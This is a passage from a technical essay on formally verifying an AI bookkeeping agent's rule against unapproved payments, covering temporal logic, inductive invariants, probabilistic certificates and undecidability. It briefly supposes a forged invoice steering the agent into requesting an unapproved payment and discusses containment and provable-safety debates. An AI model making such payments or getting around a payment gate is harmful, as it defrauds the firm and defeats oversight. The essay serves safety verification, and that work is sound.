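To see why, let $P_1, P_2, \dots$ be safety properties, and suppose that for each $n$ some run $\sigma_n$ satisfies the first $n$ of them. A log entry has only finitely many possible values, so the argument behind König's lemma gives an infinite run $\sigma$ whose every finite prefix is also a prefix of infinitely many $\sigma_n$. If $\sigma$ violated some $P_j$, it would have a bad prefix for $P_j$. Infinitely many $\sigma_n$ would share that prefix, including one with $n \geq j$. But that $\sigma_n$ satisfies $P_j$, so it cannot start with a bad prefix for $P_j$. Therefore $\sigma$ satisfies every $P_j$.

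When we try this on $\Gamma$, each run $\sigma_n$ has its first unapproved payment at time $n+1$, and the limit $\sigma$ has no unapproved payments. The limit satisfies every test result and fails only $F\,\neg p$. That formula, like "at some step the agent closes the accounts", is not a safety property. Compactness therefore fails because of $F\,\neg p$, which is the negation of the requirement the firm wants to certify.

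Acevedo's proof that LTL's axioms are complete has a similar asymmetry. The proof builds a run one step at a time out of consistent sets of formulas. Acevedo has to select the run carefully only because ordinary "until" requires its goal to occur eventually. With "weak until", which doesn't require this, any way of continuing the run would work.

This also shows which conclusions finitely many test results can support. Suppose an infinite set of safety formulas entails $\varphi$. Then the set together with $\neg\varphi$ is contradictory. If $\neg\varphi$ is also a safety property, then by compactness for safety formulas some finite part is already contradictory, so finitely many of the premises entail $\varphi$. This covers every guarantee property, such as "at some step the agent closes the accounts", because the negation of a guarantee property is a safety property, but it doesn't cover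 $G\,p$, whose negation is not a safety property.

The first $k$ results are enough to establish the bounded rule $G_{<k}\,p$. Its negation requires an unapproved payment within the first $k$ steps, so $k$ compliant steps are a bad prefix for the negation.

When the alphabet is finite, the space of runs is compact in the topological sense, and the proof for safety formulas depends on this, but LTL is not compact in the logical sense. It would be if every LTL formula defined a closed set, but LTL has negation, and the complement of a closed set is open and need not be closed. The fragment whose only temporal operator is "next" is compact, because a formula with at most $n$ nested "next" operators depends only on the first $n+1$ steps. This fragment can therefore express only bounded requirements, which exclude "always".

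### Proofs from finitely many premises

LTL still has a *weakly* complete proof system, meaning one that proves every formula that is true on all runs. Wolper (1983), in *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive*, lists eight axiom schemes and three rules, a variant of a system that Gabbay, Pnueli, Shelah and Stavi had proved complete in this sense in 1980. A program can also decide whether a formula is true on all runs. The search is finite because, for some fixed $k$, if some run satisfies a formula of length $l$, then a structure with at most $k^l$ states satisfies it.

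For *strong* completeness, the system would also have to derive everything that follows from any set of premises, including an infinite one. Acevedo proves this for finite sets by moving the premises into the formula. For example, $\varphi$ follows from $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ exactly when $\gamma_1 \rightarrow (\gamma_2 \rightarrow \varphi)$ is true on all runs, in which case the system can prove that implication. This method doesn't work for infinite sets because a formula can't contain infinitely many premises.

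No sound finitary proof system can derive $G\,p$ from the test results, whatever its axioms. A proof in such a system has finitely many lines, so it uses only finitely many premises. If it derived $G\,p$, then by soundness $G\,p$ would follow from finitely many test results, and we have just seen that it does not.

The standard rule of *necessitation*, which derives $G\,\varphi$ from $\varphi$, applies only to theorems, meaning formulas that have a proof without premises. Marinković and colleagues include this restriction in their definition of a derivation. The agent's compliance at one step is an observation and not a theorem of logic, so the rule does not let us infer "the agent always complies" from "the agent complied".

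Some authors instead take a premise to hold at every moment of the run. *Injecting Finiteness to Prove Completeness for Finite Linear Temporal Logic* (Campbell and Greenberg, 2021) defines consequence this way, so $\psi$ follows from $\varphi$ exactly when $G\,\varphi \rightarrow \psi$ is valid. "Assuming $p$" in a verification report can therefore mean "assuming $p$ now" or "assuming $p$ at all times", and a reader needs to know which is meant. Under the second reading, the step to $G\,p$ is trivial because the premise already contains it.

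### The infinitary rule and induction

Logicians can restore strong completeness if they allow rules with infinitely many premises. For "always", such a rule would be

$$\text{from } p,\; X p,\; X^2 p,\; \dots \text{ infer } G\,p.$$

Marinković and colleagues have rules of this kind for "until", and they allow infinitely long derivations. The rule is sound over the natural numbers because its premises cover every moment. The firm's testers could not use it, however, because they would first have to finish infinitely many tests.

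The induction axiom reaches the same conclusion from two premises:

$$p \wedge G(p \rightarrow X p) \;\rightarrow\; G\,p.$$

A test can establish the first premise, since it concerns a single moment. The second premise, that compliance at any step carries over to the next, is again a claim about all time. It is a safety property, so a test could refute it but not confirm it. The firm's 1,000-step log contains 999 instances of it, one for each pair of neighbouring steps. These instances do not entail $G(p \rightarrow X p)$, just as the 1,000 results do not entail $G\,p$.

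Induction gives the firm a different kind of claim to establish. $G(p \rightarrow X p)$ relates each state only to the next one, so the firm may be able to prove it, or something stronger, from a description of how the agent takes a single step, without observing any steps.

### Time orders in which the contradictory set is satisfied

No finite proof derives a contradiction from $\Gamma$. The set is contradictory only if time has the order of the natural numbers, and it is true in some other orders.

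Take the natural numbers and put a copy of all the integers after them:

$$0,\;1,\;2,\;\dots \quad \dots,\;-2',\;-1',\;0',\;1',\;2',\;\dots$$

Every moment has a next moment, but moving one step at a time from 0 only ever reaches ordinary numbers. Suppose the agent makes one unapproved payment, at $0'$, and complies at every other moment. All the statements $X^n p$ are then true at time 0, because they only concern ordinary numbers. $F\,\neg p$ is also true, because $0'$ comes later than 0, so all of $\Gamma$ is satisfied.

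The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this order to show how induction can fail. Let $p$ be true at all the natural numbers and false at all the integers that follow. Then every moment at which $p$ holds has a successor at which $p$ holds, but $p$ is not always true. Adopting the induction axiom excludes this arrangement.

The axiom does not exclude the run with a single violation at $0'$, because $p$ holds at $-1'$ and fails one step later, which makes the premise $G(p \rightarrow X p)$ false and so satisfies the axiom. Every LTL formula in $p$ that is valid over the natural numbers is also true at the start of this run. "Eventually" and "until" can reach a violation at any distance, but a formula can measure that distance only by counting steps with "next", and it contains only finitely many of those operators. Each formula therefore has the same truth value whether the violation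 is at $0'$ or at a sufficiently distant ordinary time. Any further axioms about $p$ that excluded this run would also exclude ordinary runs in which the violation comes very late.

The compactness of first-order logic implies that orders of this kind exist. If we translate $\Gamma$ into first-order statements about moments, some structure satisfies them all. That structure can't be the natural numbers, so it has to contain moments beyond them.

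No deployed agent reaches a step with infinitely many steps before it, so $G\,p$ does follow from the complete list of results. But nobody can have the complete list, and no finite argument can replace it without a premise about all time.

### Rules about an unlimited number of invoices

So far $p$ has been a single statement. Written out in full, the payment rule concerns every invoice:

$$G\,\forall x\,(\text{pay}(x) \rightarrow \text{approved}(x)).$$

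If the firm had only 500 invoices, it could replace this formula with 500 formulas of ordinary LTL. With no limit on the number of invoices, the formula belongs to *first-order temporal logic*, which adds "for all" and "there is" to the temporal operators. Over the natural numbers, this logic is not even weakly complete. No program can list all of its valid formulas, so no axiom system with mechanically checkable proofs can prove them all. Hodkinson and Reynolds write in their survey *Temporal Logic* that undecidability results from the 1960s hindered the development of this logic.

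The reason is that its formulas can describe arithmetic exactly. They can express that one object is "current" at every moment, that zero is current at time 0, and that each current object is followed by its successor. They can also express the usual axioms that different numbers have different successors and that zero is the successor of nothing, and they can require that the successor relation never change. The final requirement is that every object be current at some time. Each object then turns up after finitely many steps, so the objects match the natural numbers one for one. First-order logic without time cannot express the final requirement, so it can't rule out extra, non-standard numbers.

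If we add the usual rules for addition and multiplication, the description determines all of arithmetic, so an arithmetical sentence $A$ is true exactly if "description $\rightarrow A$" is valid. A program that listed all valid formulas could therefore list all truths of arithmetic, which Gödel's work implies is impossible.

The firm can still prove particular rules, and it can avoid the general problem by restricting how it writes them. In *monodic* formulas, each part that begins with a temporal operator may refer to at most one unspecified object. A program can again list the valid monodic formulas that don't use the equality sign. The rule "every invoice eventually gets a decision" is monodic because the part with "eventually" concerns one invoice. The rule "if a supplier complains about a clerk, that clerk never again handles that supplier's invoices" is not monodic because the part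 with "never again" concerns both a supplier and a clerk.

### Requirements that LTL formulas cannot express

Temporal logic is also limited in what it can express. The standard measure of this limit comes from Hans Kamp's 1968 dissertation, which compared temporal logic with first-order formulas about the moments of a run. These formulas can express that one moment comes before another, that a statement is true at a moment, and that some moment, or every moment, meets a condition. An example is "Whenever the agent pays, there is an earlier moment at which a manager approved, and no moment in between at which the manager withdrew the approval."

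Rabinovich (2014) states in *A Proof of Kamp's Theorem* that every first-order formula about one moment has an equivalent temporal formula that uses only "until" and its past counterpart "since", provided that the time order has no gaps. This condition holds for the natural and real numbers but not for the rational numbers. LTL has no "since", but it doesn't need it for requirements on whole runs. Gabbay, Pnueli, Shelah and Stavi proved the theorem for future operators alone, as Kumar (2010) explains in *The Expressive Power of Linear-time Temporal Logic*.

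Rabinovich's proof rewrites each first-order formula as a combination of simple descriptions. A description lists finitely many moments in order, with a condition for each moment and a condition that holds throughout each interval between them. Nested "untils" can express this directly by saying that one condition holds until the first listed moment, another until the next, and so on. The hard step is showing that the negation of a description is also a combination of descriptions. The temporal formula can be so much longer than the original that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds its length in terms of the original's length.

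Logicians called temporal logic "expressively complete" because of Kamp's theorem. Wolper thought this was a poor name for computer science, because first-order logic cannot express some simple requirements either. His example is the requirement that $p$ be true at every even step, with no restriction on the odd steps.

The obvious formula requires $p$ at time 0, not-$p$ after each $p$, and $p$ after each not-$p$. It wrongly rejects the run in which $p$ is always true, which meets the requirement. To prove that no formula expresses the requirement, Wolper considers runs in which $p$ is true for the first $i$ steps, false once, and true forever after. He shows by induction on the structure of formulas that a formula with $n$ "next" operators has the same truth value on all such runs with $i$ greater than $n$.

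A formula with ten "next" operators can't distinguish a run whose only gap is at time 12 from one whose only gap is at time 13. Only the first run violates the requirement, so the formula misclassifies one of them. The same argument works for every second, third or hundredth step. The firm therefore can't use LTL to require the agent to compare the ledger with the bank's records at times 0, 100, 200 and so on, while leaving it free to do so at other times.

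This requirement is still a safety property and is easy to monitor. If the agent skips the comparison at time 300, the first 301 steps are a bad prefix, which a program with a counter can detect. Whether a finite log can refute a requirement therefore does not depend on whether LTL can express it.

A *Büchi automaton* reads a run one step at a time, moves between finitely many states, and accepts the run if it visits accepting states infinitely often. Wolper's example needs only two states, and the automaton alternates between them, requiring $p$ at even steps and allowing anything at odd steps. Wolper extended the logic with an operator for each grammar of a simple type, which can generate patterns like "$p$, anything, $p$, anything". In terms of the standard complexity classes, deciding whether a formula is satisfiable is no harder in the extended logic than in LTL.

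The firm can solve this more simply by also recording in each log entry whether the step number is a multiple of 100. The requirement then becomes $G(\text{hundredth} \rightarrow \text{compared})$, which is ordinary LTL. Bounded versions don't have this problem, because LTL can express any requirement on the first 1,000 steps by naming the steps one at a time with "next".

### Waits that stay within some limit

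Automata are also limited when designers read "eventually" as "within some unspecified number of steps". As Almagor, Hirshfeld and Kupferman (2010) point out in *Promptness in ω-regular automata*, acceptance depends only on which states a run visits infinitely often, and the time between visits can be arbitrarily long. A short argument proves that no Büchi automaton accepts exactly the runs whose waits stay below some limit.

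Suppose that such an automaton existed. We can build an automaton for the runs in which every request gets an answer, however late. Standard constructions would then let us combine the two into an automaton $D$ that accepts exactly the runs in which every request gets an answer but the waits have no upper bound. In one such run, the agent answers the first request after one step, the second after two, the third after three, and so on. While $D$ reads this run, it returns to some accepting state infinitely often. We can take the stretch between two visits to that state and repeat it forever after the first visit, and $D$ accepts this new run too. But a run that repeats the same finite stretch forever either leaves some request without an answer or has a longest wait, so $D$ should have rejected it. Therefore the automaton we started with can't exist.

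LTL formulas are less expressive than Büchi automata, so LTL can't express the requirement either. Kupferman and colleagues designed Prompt-LTL to express such requirements. It extends LTL with an operator $F_{\mathbf p}$, "promptly". To evaluate a formula $\psi$, we choose a number $k$ and replace every $F_{\mathbf p}$ with "within $k$ steps". A system satisfies $\psi$ if some single $k$ works for all its runs.

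One $k$ has to serve the whole system, which is stricter than a limit for each run. Imagine an agent that picks a whole number $n$ at the start and then answers every request after exactly $n$ steps. Each of its runs has a longest wait. No $k$ covers them all, so the agent violates

$$G(\text{request} \rightarrow F_{\mathbf p}\,\text{answer}).$$

The logic helps people analyse a description of a system, but it is of little use to testers, because no finite log can refute an unspecified limit.

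### When time has a last step

In 2013, Giuseppe De Giacomo and Moshe Vardi studied the finite-run version of LTL, which Dantas and colleagues use for agents' plans, under the name LTL$_f$ ($f$ for "finite"). It has the same symbols as LTL, and Campbell and Greenberg recount that for nearly thirty years after Pnueli's paper, researchers believed that proofs about infinite runs remained sound for finite ones. Then Baier and McIlraith observed that some formulas are valid only when runs are infinite.

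The simplest of these is "there is always a next step", which is true on every infinite run and false on every finite one. Its negation is "eventually there is no next step".

The meaning of $G\,F\,p$ changes in a less obvious way. On an infinite run it requires $p$ to be true infinitely often, but on a finite run it means only that $p$ is true at the last step. This is because $F\,p$ has to hold at the last step, and since no later step exists, $p$ itself has to be true there. Conversely, if $p$ is true at the last step, then $F\,p$ holds at every step.

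Suppose the firm writes "the agent backs up the ledger without end" as $G\,F\,\text{backup}$ and gives the formula to a tool that uses LTL$_f$. A 1,000-step log with a single backup, at step 1,000, passes. A log with 999 backups and none at step 1,000 fails. Both verdicts depend only on whether there is a backup at the last step, not on whether the backups would have continued.

The table compares the two readings for several formulas. The last two columns concern a run that continues after the log stops.

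| Formula | On an infinite run | On a 1,000-step run | Does a pass carry over to the full run? | Does a failure carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $F\,p$ | $p$ at some step | $p$ at one of the 1,000 steps | Yes | No |
| $G\,p$ | $p$ at every step | $p$ at each of the 1,000 steps | No | Yes |
| $G\,F\,p$ | $p$ infinitely often | $p$ at step 1,000 | No | No |
| $F\,G\,p$ | $p$ at every step from some step on | $p$ at step 1,000 | No | No |
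| $G(\text{request} \rightarrow F\,\text{answer})$ | Every request gets an answer | No request is still waiting at step 1,000 | No | No |

$G\,F\,p$ and $F\,G\,p$ are equivalent on finite runs but not on infinite ones. An agent that forever alternates between $p$ and not-$p$ satisfies $G\,F\,p$ but violates $F\,G\,p$. A firm that wants $F\,G\,p$, the stronger requirement, and tests it in LTL$_f$ can't tell from the verdict which of the two it has tested.

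The same error can affect proofs. In *Finite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Roşu describes a system in which every action $a$ must be followed by a step in which $a$ or $b$ occurs. On finite runs, if $a$ occurs at the start, $b$ must eventually occur. Let $a$ be "the agent is waiting for a manager" and $b$ be "the manager replies". A tool based on LTL$_f$ could then prove that the manager eventually replies, without any assumption about how managers behave. The proof works because the run must end, and it can't end on a waiting step, since every waiting step requires another step after it. On an infinite run, the agent may wait forever.

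Roşu's proof system for finite runs depends explicitly on runs having an end. Its central rule, *coinduction*, lets us conclude $\varphi$ if we can prove that $\varphi$ holds now whenever it holds at the next step, where "at the next step" counts as true when there is no next step. The rule is sound because the argument can start at the last step, where the condition is automatically met, and work backwards. Infinite runs have no last step, and over them the rule would let us prove a contradiction. If $\varphi$ is always false, then "$\varphi$ at the next step" is also false, so "if $\varphi$ at the next step, then $\varphi$ now" is true, and the rule would yield $\varphi$.

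Campbell and Greenberg use more conventional axioms. They keep the usual induction rule, adapt the other axioms to finite time, and add an axiom that time eventually ends. Any guarantee derived in their system may depend on that axiom.

An LTL$_f$ result can be translated correctly into LTL. Roşu extends each finite run with an endless series of end markers and adjusts the formula to ignore them. The original formula holds on every finite run if and only if the adjusted one holds on every infinite run *in which an end marker eventually appears*. A reader who takes an LTL$_f$ pass for an LTL guarantee leaves out this condition. In deployment A, the firm can make the condition true because it stops every run at 1,000 steps. In deployment C, the marker never appears, so a proof in LTL$_f$ doesn't guarantee anything about the run.

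## Proving a requirement for all time from the system's code

To use the induction axiom, the firm has to show that every step preserves its rule, which it can sometimes do by reading the code. A program has finitely many instructions, and its code specifies what each one does to the state. If no instruction can turn a good state into a bad one, a program that starts in a good state stays in one however long it runs.

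The rule is hard to prove for the language model, because nobody knows how to work out from its billions of parameters which tool calls it will make. The firm can instead put a small program, the *payment gate*, between the agent and the bank, and prove the rule for the gate.

### A rule that is true but not inductive

The gate keeps three yes-or-no values. *Approved* means the ledger holds an approval for the current invoice, *armed* means the gate is ready to pay it, and *paying* means the gate is paying it at this step. All three start as "no". Each step is one of five moves.

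| Move | When the gate allows it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Not paying | Nothing changes |
| Record a manager's approval | Not paying | *Approved* becomes "yes" |
| Arm | Approved and not paying | *Armed* becomes "yes" |
| Pay | Armed and not paying | *Paying* becomes "yes" |
| Clear | Paying | All three become "no" |

The gate checks only *armed*, not *approved*, before it pays. The rule that *paying* implies *approved* still holds, because the gate can't become armed without an approval and it clears both values together.

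A direct proof by induction still fails. The rule holds at the start, but one state that complies with it can lead to a state that breaks it. In the compliant state, the gate is armed, has no approval and is not yet paying. No payment is under way, so the rule holds, but the move "pay" then leads to an unapproved payment. The gate never reaches this state, but the induction step must cover every compliant state, and the rule alone does not exclude this one. *Verifying Reachability Properties with 𝑘-induction* (2026), a set of lecture slides from TU Graz, illustrates the same problem with a diagram of five states.

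The remedy is to prove something stronger. An *inductive invariant* is a condition on states that meets the three requirements in Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*: it holds in every initial state, no step destroys it, and it excludes a violation. For the gate, the following condition works:

$$(\text{armed} \rightarrow \text{approved}) \;\wedge\; (\text{paying} \rightarrow \text{approved}).$$

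The condition holds at the start, when all three values are "no". Waiting changes nothing, and recording an approval cannot make the condition false. The gate arms only if it has an approval. When it pays, it is armed, so by the first half of the condition it has an approval. Clearing returns the gate to its starting state. The second half of the condition is the rule itself, so the proof is complete and covers deployment C as well as A and B.

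Five of the eight combinations of the three values satisfy the invariant, and the gate can reach only four of those five. An invariant can therefore include states the system never reaches, as long as every state it includes meets the requirement and no step leads from an included state to an excluded one.

Suppose a programmer adds a move that lets a manager withdraw an approval, which sets *approved* back to "no". If the gate was already armed, this move breaks the invariant, and the next payment can violate the rule. The firm finds the mistake by checking this one move. Its 3,000 test runs would have found it only if a manager had withdrawn an approval between arming and paying. If withdrawing an approval also disarms the gate, the proof holds again.

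The proof covers every order in which the agent might request the moves, so it still holds if the firm replaces the language model or if a forged invoice causes the model to request a payment.

If a system meets a "never" requirement, the set of all states it can reach is an inductive invariant. The system starts in this set and never leaves it, and no state in the set violates the requirement. But a proof needs a description of the set that makes these three conditions checkable, and finding one can be as hard as deciding whether the system meets the requirement.

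### Induction over several steps

Computers can sometimes prove a requirement without a person inventing an invariant. Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck (2000), in *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver*, describe a method now known as *k-induction*. A SAT solver is a program that either finds values that make a logical formula true or establishes that there are none. The method uses it for two checks:

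1. The first $k$ states of every run comply.
2. Any $k$ compliant states in a row lead only to another compliant state.

Ordinary induction is the case $k = 1$. A larger $k$ makes the second check easier to pass, because a stray state like "armed without approval" can make the check fail only if a compliant history of length $k$ leads up to it.

This is still not enough for the payment gate, which could wait in the stray state for any number of steps and then pay. Each such history is compliant until the payment, so the second check fails for every $k$. Sheeran and colleagues therefore consider only histories in which no state occurs twice. This restriction misses no violations, because any run that reaches a violation through a loop has a shorter version without the loop. The gate now passes at $k = 2$. The stray state can be entered only from itself, so no history of two *different* compliant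 states leads to an unapproved payment.

With the restriction, the method eventually gives an answer for every system with finitely many states, but $k$ may have to be very large. TU Graz describes a machine in which a long chain of unreachable compliant states leads to a bad one, so $k$ must exceed the chain's length. The formula also grows roughly with the square of $k$, because it must require each pair of states to differ. Sheeran and colleagues were nonetheless surprised by how small a $k$ sufficed for most of the examples they tried. They also used the method on real circuit designs at the chip maker Xilinx.

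A good invariant can make a proof much shorter. The TU Graz slides include a program that counts from 0 up to $n$, returns to 0 and starts again. We can prove that the counter never exceeds $n$ by following the program until a state repeats, but this takes about $n$ steps. Induction takes one step for any $n$, because a counter equal to $n$ goes to 0 and a counter below $n$ goes up by one, to at most $n$.

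### Bounding the chance of ever failing

An invariant rules out every violation, so a system can't have one if an unlucky run of random events could break the requirement. Suppose the agent pays bills from an account that must never be empty. The balance starts at $20,000, and at each step it rises by $1,000 with probability 0.6 or falls by $1,000 with probability 0.4. Twenty falls in a row would empty the account, so the firm can't prove that the account will never be empty, but it can prove that the account is unlikely ever to be empty.

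The proof uses a function $V$ that gives every state a number of at least 0, and gives every violating state a number of at least 1. From any state, the average value of $V$ one step later must not exceed its present value. Probabilists call a process with this last feature a *supermartingale*, and control engineers call such a function a *barrier certificate*. If the system starts in state $s_0$, then

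$$\Pr(\text{a violation ever occurs}) \;\le\; V(s_0).$$

This is a form of Ville's inequality, which *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (2025) uses to derive such a bound for all time. To see why it holds, suppose each run stops at its first violation, and let $p_n$ be the probability of a violation within $n$ steps. The average of $V$ after $n$ steps is at least $p_n$, because $V$ is at least 1 in the runs that have had a violation and at least 0 in the others. The average never rises, so it is at most $V(s_0)$. Therefore $p_n \le V(s_0)$ for every $n$, and this bound doesn't grow with $n$.

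For the account with balance $x$, we can take $V(x) = (2/3)^x$. The average one step later is

$$0.6\,(2/3)^{x+1} + 0.4\,(2/3)^{x-1} = (2/3)^x,$$

so it doesn't rise. $V$ is 1 when the account is empty and about 0.0003 when it holds 20 units. The chance that the account is ever empty is therefore at most 0.03%, even in a run without end.

*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) describes these functions as the probabilistic counterpart of inductive invariants. Both reduce a claim about the whole run to a condition on one step.

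The one-step condition is hard to meet. Suppose the firm moves any money above 40 units to another account. From a balance of 40, the average of $V$ then rises slightly, because the balance can fall but not rise. The bound no longer applies. The account is certain to run empty eventually, because every stretch of 40 steps has some fixed chance of being all falls. For the same reason, no useful certificate of this kind exists for an agent that has the same small chance of a violation at every step.

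*Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2018) uses a weaker condition, which allows the average to rise by up to $c$ per step. The chance of a violation within $T$ steps is then at most $V(s_0) + cT$. For the account with the limit of 40 units, $c$ is about 0.000000018. The bound is still 0.03% for the 1,000 steps of deployment A, but 1.8% for the million steps of deployment B. This condition gives no bound for deployment C.

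Certificates can also prove that something good eventually happens, which no finite log can do for many requirements. Giacobbe and colleagues give the example of a robot that starts at distance 10 from its target and, at each step, moves 0.01 closer with probability 3/4 or 0.01 farther away with probability 1/4. Its distance shrinks by 0.005 per step on average. Since the distance can't keep shrinking forever without the robot reaching the target, the robot gets there with probability 1. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general version that covers every requirement LTL can express, including the rule that every invoice gets a decision.

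### How large the certified systems are

We could guess $V$ in all these examples. For more complicated systems, researchers train a neural network to serve as $V$ and then have a computer verify the conditions over the whole state space. They can do the same when the system's *controller*, the part that chooses its actions, is also a neural network.

In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) divided the state space into cells and computed bounds on the network's output that hold throughout each cell. For each of four systems with two or three state variables, they trained a neural controller and its certificate together and proved a probability of at least 95% that the system reaches its goal without first entering an unsafe state. The hardest, a three-variable model of NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft, took 167,411 cells and about 23 hours. When they needed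 only a certificate, they handled up to five variables, with 342,208 cells and about 32 hours of computing. The number of cells can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

Kong and colleagues also have a faster method, which checks the conditions at randomly sampled states. It handled ten variables in about a minute and a half, but it establishes only, with high confidence, that the conditions hold outside some small region. The conditions may fail inside that region, so if a run can pass through it, the bound on the chance of failure no longer follows.

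The certificates are often tiny. One comparison in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) used networks of five to ten neurons, and the shallowest was not expressive enough for complex systems.

Much larger systems can be certified if they have a helpful structure. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) certifies a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables and a traffic network with 1,000. These systems are *monotone*, meaning that if one state is at least as large as another in every variable, it stays so as both evolve. On a road network, for instance, more cars now mean at least as many cars later. Checking a finite number of places on the boundary of the safe region is then enough to certify the system.

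A language model's input text has no known ordering of this kind. It is also thousands of tokens long, while the general methods with hard guarantees handle up to about five variables. Abate and colleagues name poor scaling to large or continuous state spaces as a main obstacle, and propose getting certificates from reinforcement learning instead. They prove that, with a suitable reward, the value function that training produces is itself a certificate, provided the trained policy meets the requirement. Their experiments so far use small grid worlds. For the bookkeeping agent, the firm can therefore hope for a proof about the payment gate, but not yet about the model that sends requests to it.

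### No method works for every program

Proving the payment gate correct took five short checks. Many agents also write and run programs, so the firm might want a tool that decides, for any program the agent writes, whether that program could ever make an unapproved payment.

"This program never makes an unapproved payment" means that for *every* number $n$, the program makes no such payment within $n$ steps. We can check this for any single $n$ by running the program for $n$ steps. Logicians call a statement that every number passes some finite check a $\Pi_1$ statement ("pi one"). Its negation, that *some* number fails the check, is a $\Sigma_1$ statement ("sigma one"), and finding one such number proves it.

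In *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca and colleagues used the halting problem to show that no tool can decide such questions for all programs. In the firm's terms, the argument goes as follows:

1. Take any program $M$ and any input $w$ for it.
2. Write a new program that first runs $M$ on $w$ internally, without making payments. If $M$ ever halts, the new program pays an unapproved bill.
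3. The new program is safe exactly if $M$ never halts on $w$.
4. A tool that correctly sorted all programs into safe and unsafe would therefore also determine, for every $M$ and $w$, whether $M$ halts.

Alan Turing's 1936 work rules this out. Suppose a tool $D$ could always determine whether a program halts. We could then write a program $G$ that reads a program's text and uses $D$ to check whether that program halts when it reads its own text. $G$ loops forever if $D$ outputs "yes" and halts if $D$ outputs "no". When $G$ reads its own text, either output from $D$ is wrong.

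Pérez-Acle proves that even a weaker tool, one that eventually confirms every safe program but may run forever on unsafe ones, is impossible. We could start such a tool on the program from step 2 and run $M$ at the same time. Either $M$ would halt or the tool would confirm that it never does, so we would again have solved the halting problem. A tool can still confirm any violation of a "never" rule.

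For the rule that every request gets an answer, he proves that neither compliance nor violation can be confirmed in general. One program simulates $M$ for $n$ steps when it receives request number $n$, and answers only if $M$ has not halted by then. It answers every request if and only if $M$ never halts, so a tool that confirmed compliance would confirm that $M$ never halts. Another program answers each request only after a simulation of $M$ has halted. It fails to answer if and only if $M$ never halts, so a tool that confirmed violations would also confirm that $M$ never halts.

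Undecidability does not prevent a proof about a particular program, such as the payment gate, although Kang and Kim point out that people often misread it that way. The theorem rules out a single procedure that is right about all programs. A tool that can return "don't know" can still be useful.

Any tool that never wrongly certifies a program must fail to certify some safe programs, and Pérez-Acle constructs such a program for each tool. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety that the tool would accept, and misbehaves if it finds one. Any such certificate would therefore be false. Since the tool never accepts a false certificate, the search never succeeds and the program is safe. The program is not much longer than the tool. In his demonstration with four simple certifiers, the extra code came to fewer than 950 characters.

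We have just proved in a few sentences that this program is safe, although the tool can't. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) formalize this comparison for the question of whether a program halts. They prove that if an AI system never makes a false claim, and people assume that it never does, then for some programs those people can easily prove that the program halts, but the system must abstain. The human proof depends on that assumption, so someone who doubts the system's accuracy can't complete it either.

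### What a time limit changes

Deployment B ends after a million steps, and a time limit makes the question decidable. A checker can find out whether a program misbehaves within $T$ steps by running it for $T$ steps. Can the checker save time by reading the code instead?

A checker can be much faster than running the program in some cases, but Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can be both always right and always much faster. For any checker, he constructs a program that runs the checker on the program's own code. The program misbehaves before step $T$ if the checker answers "safe" well before then, and does nothing if the checker answers "unsafe". An always-correct checker must therefore take $T$ steps on this program, up to a constant factor.

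He also ran this construction against eight checkers, with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that simulated the program for the whole period was right every time. Each of the other seven was wrong about its own adversary at every time limit, including one that simulated half the period and one that searched the code for the forbidden operation.

Better search doesn't remove these limits. AI systems in 2026 are good at finding software flaws, but a strong model's failure to find an attack doesn't prove that a program is safe. Kang and Kim consider any search that proposes attacks, tests each one, and reports "no violation found" after a number of attempts that may depend on the program. They prove that this report is wrong for infinitely many unsafe programs, no matter how well the proposer was trained. If it were wrong for only finitely many, adding a list of those exceptions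 would make the procedure right about every program, which is impossible.

A model that is better at proposing attacks finds more violations in a given number of attempts, so if it finds none, that is better evidence than the same result from a weaker model. The evidence still covers only the attacks the model tried.

### How often the obstacle appears

These proofs use programs designed to defeat a checker. To see how ordinary programs behave, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random ones, 200,000 at each even length from 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6% were unsafe, and the median first violation among those came between steps 2 and 6, depending on the program's length.

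Among the longest programs, an 8-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, a 16-step test missed 2.9%, and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. A 64-step test missed two programs in the whole sample, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. Short tests did worse as the programs grew longer, so 128 steps may not be enough for larger programs.

For confidentiality, by contrast, a test that compared what a program publishes under two different secrets kept rejecting up to 0.37% of compliant programs, no matter how long it ran. The rejected programs publish the same endless sequence under both secrets but at different speeds, so at any cutoff one output is longer than the other.

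Pérez-Acle's Goldbach program passed all his tests. A counterpart built on the false claim that every square is below one million failed at step 1,001. It would have passed a test of 1,000 steps, the length of the firm's own runs.

The simulations give some reason for optimism, because the obstacle is a worst case that did not show up in typical random programs once the test was moderately long. But Pérez-Acle left out programs whose long-run behaviour he couldn't determine, and these could include some that misbehave very late. Random instructions are also a poor model of business software, which is full of deliberate delays. For example, a one-day test will not show whether an ordinary program that deletes records after 90 days deletes the right ones.

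### The dispute over proofs for AI systems

Some researchers want AI safety to rest on proofs. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro argued that building systems which provably meet human requirements is the only way to guarantee control of very capable AI, and that AI itself would soon make the necessary proofs practical. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues described a general scheme with three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that, under the model, the AI meets the specification.

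Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), and other critics object that a proof applies to the world only as far as the symbols in its model describe the world correctly. Building an accurate model may be feasible for a payment gate with three values, but a model for an AI that could persuade people or design a pathogen would have to include human minds and bodies, and nobody can model those accurately enough.

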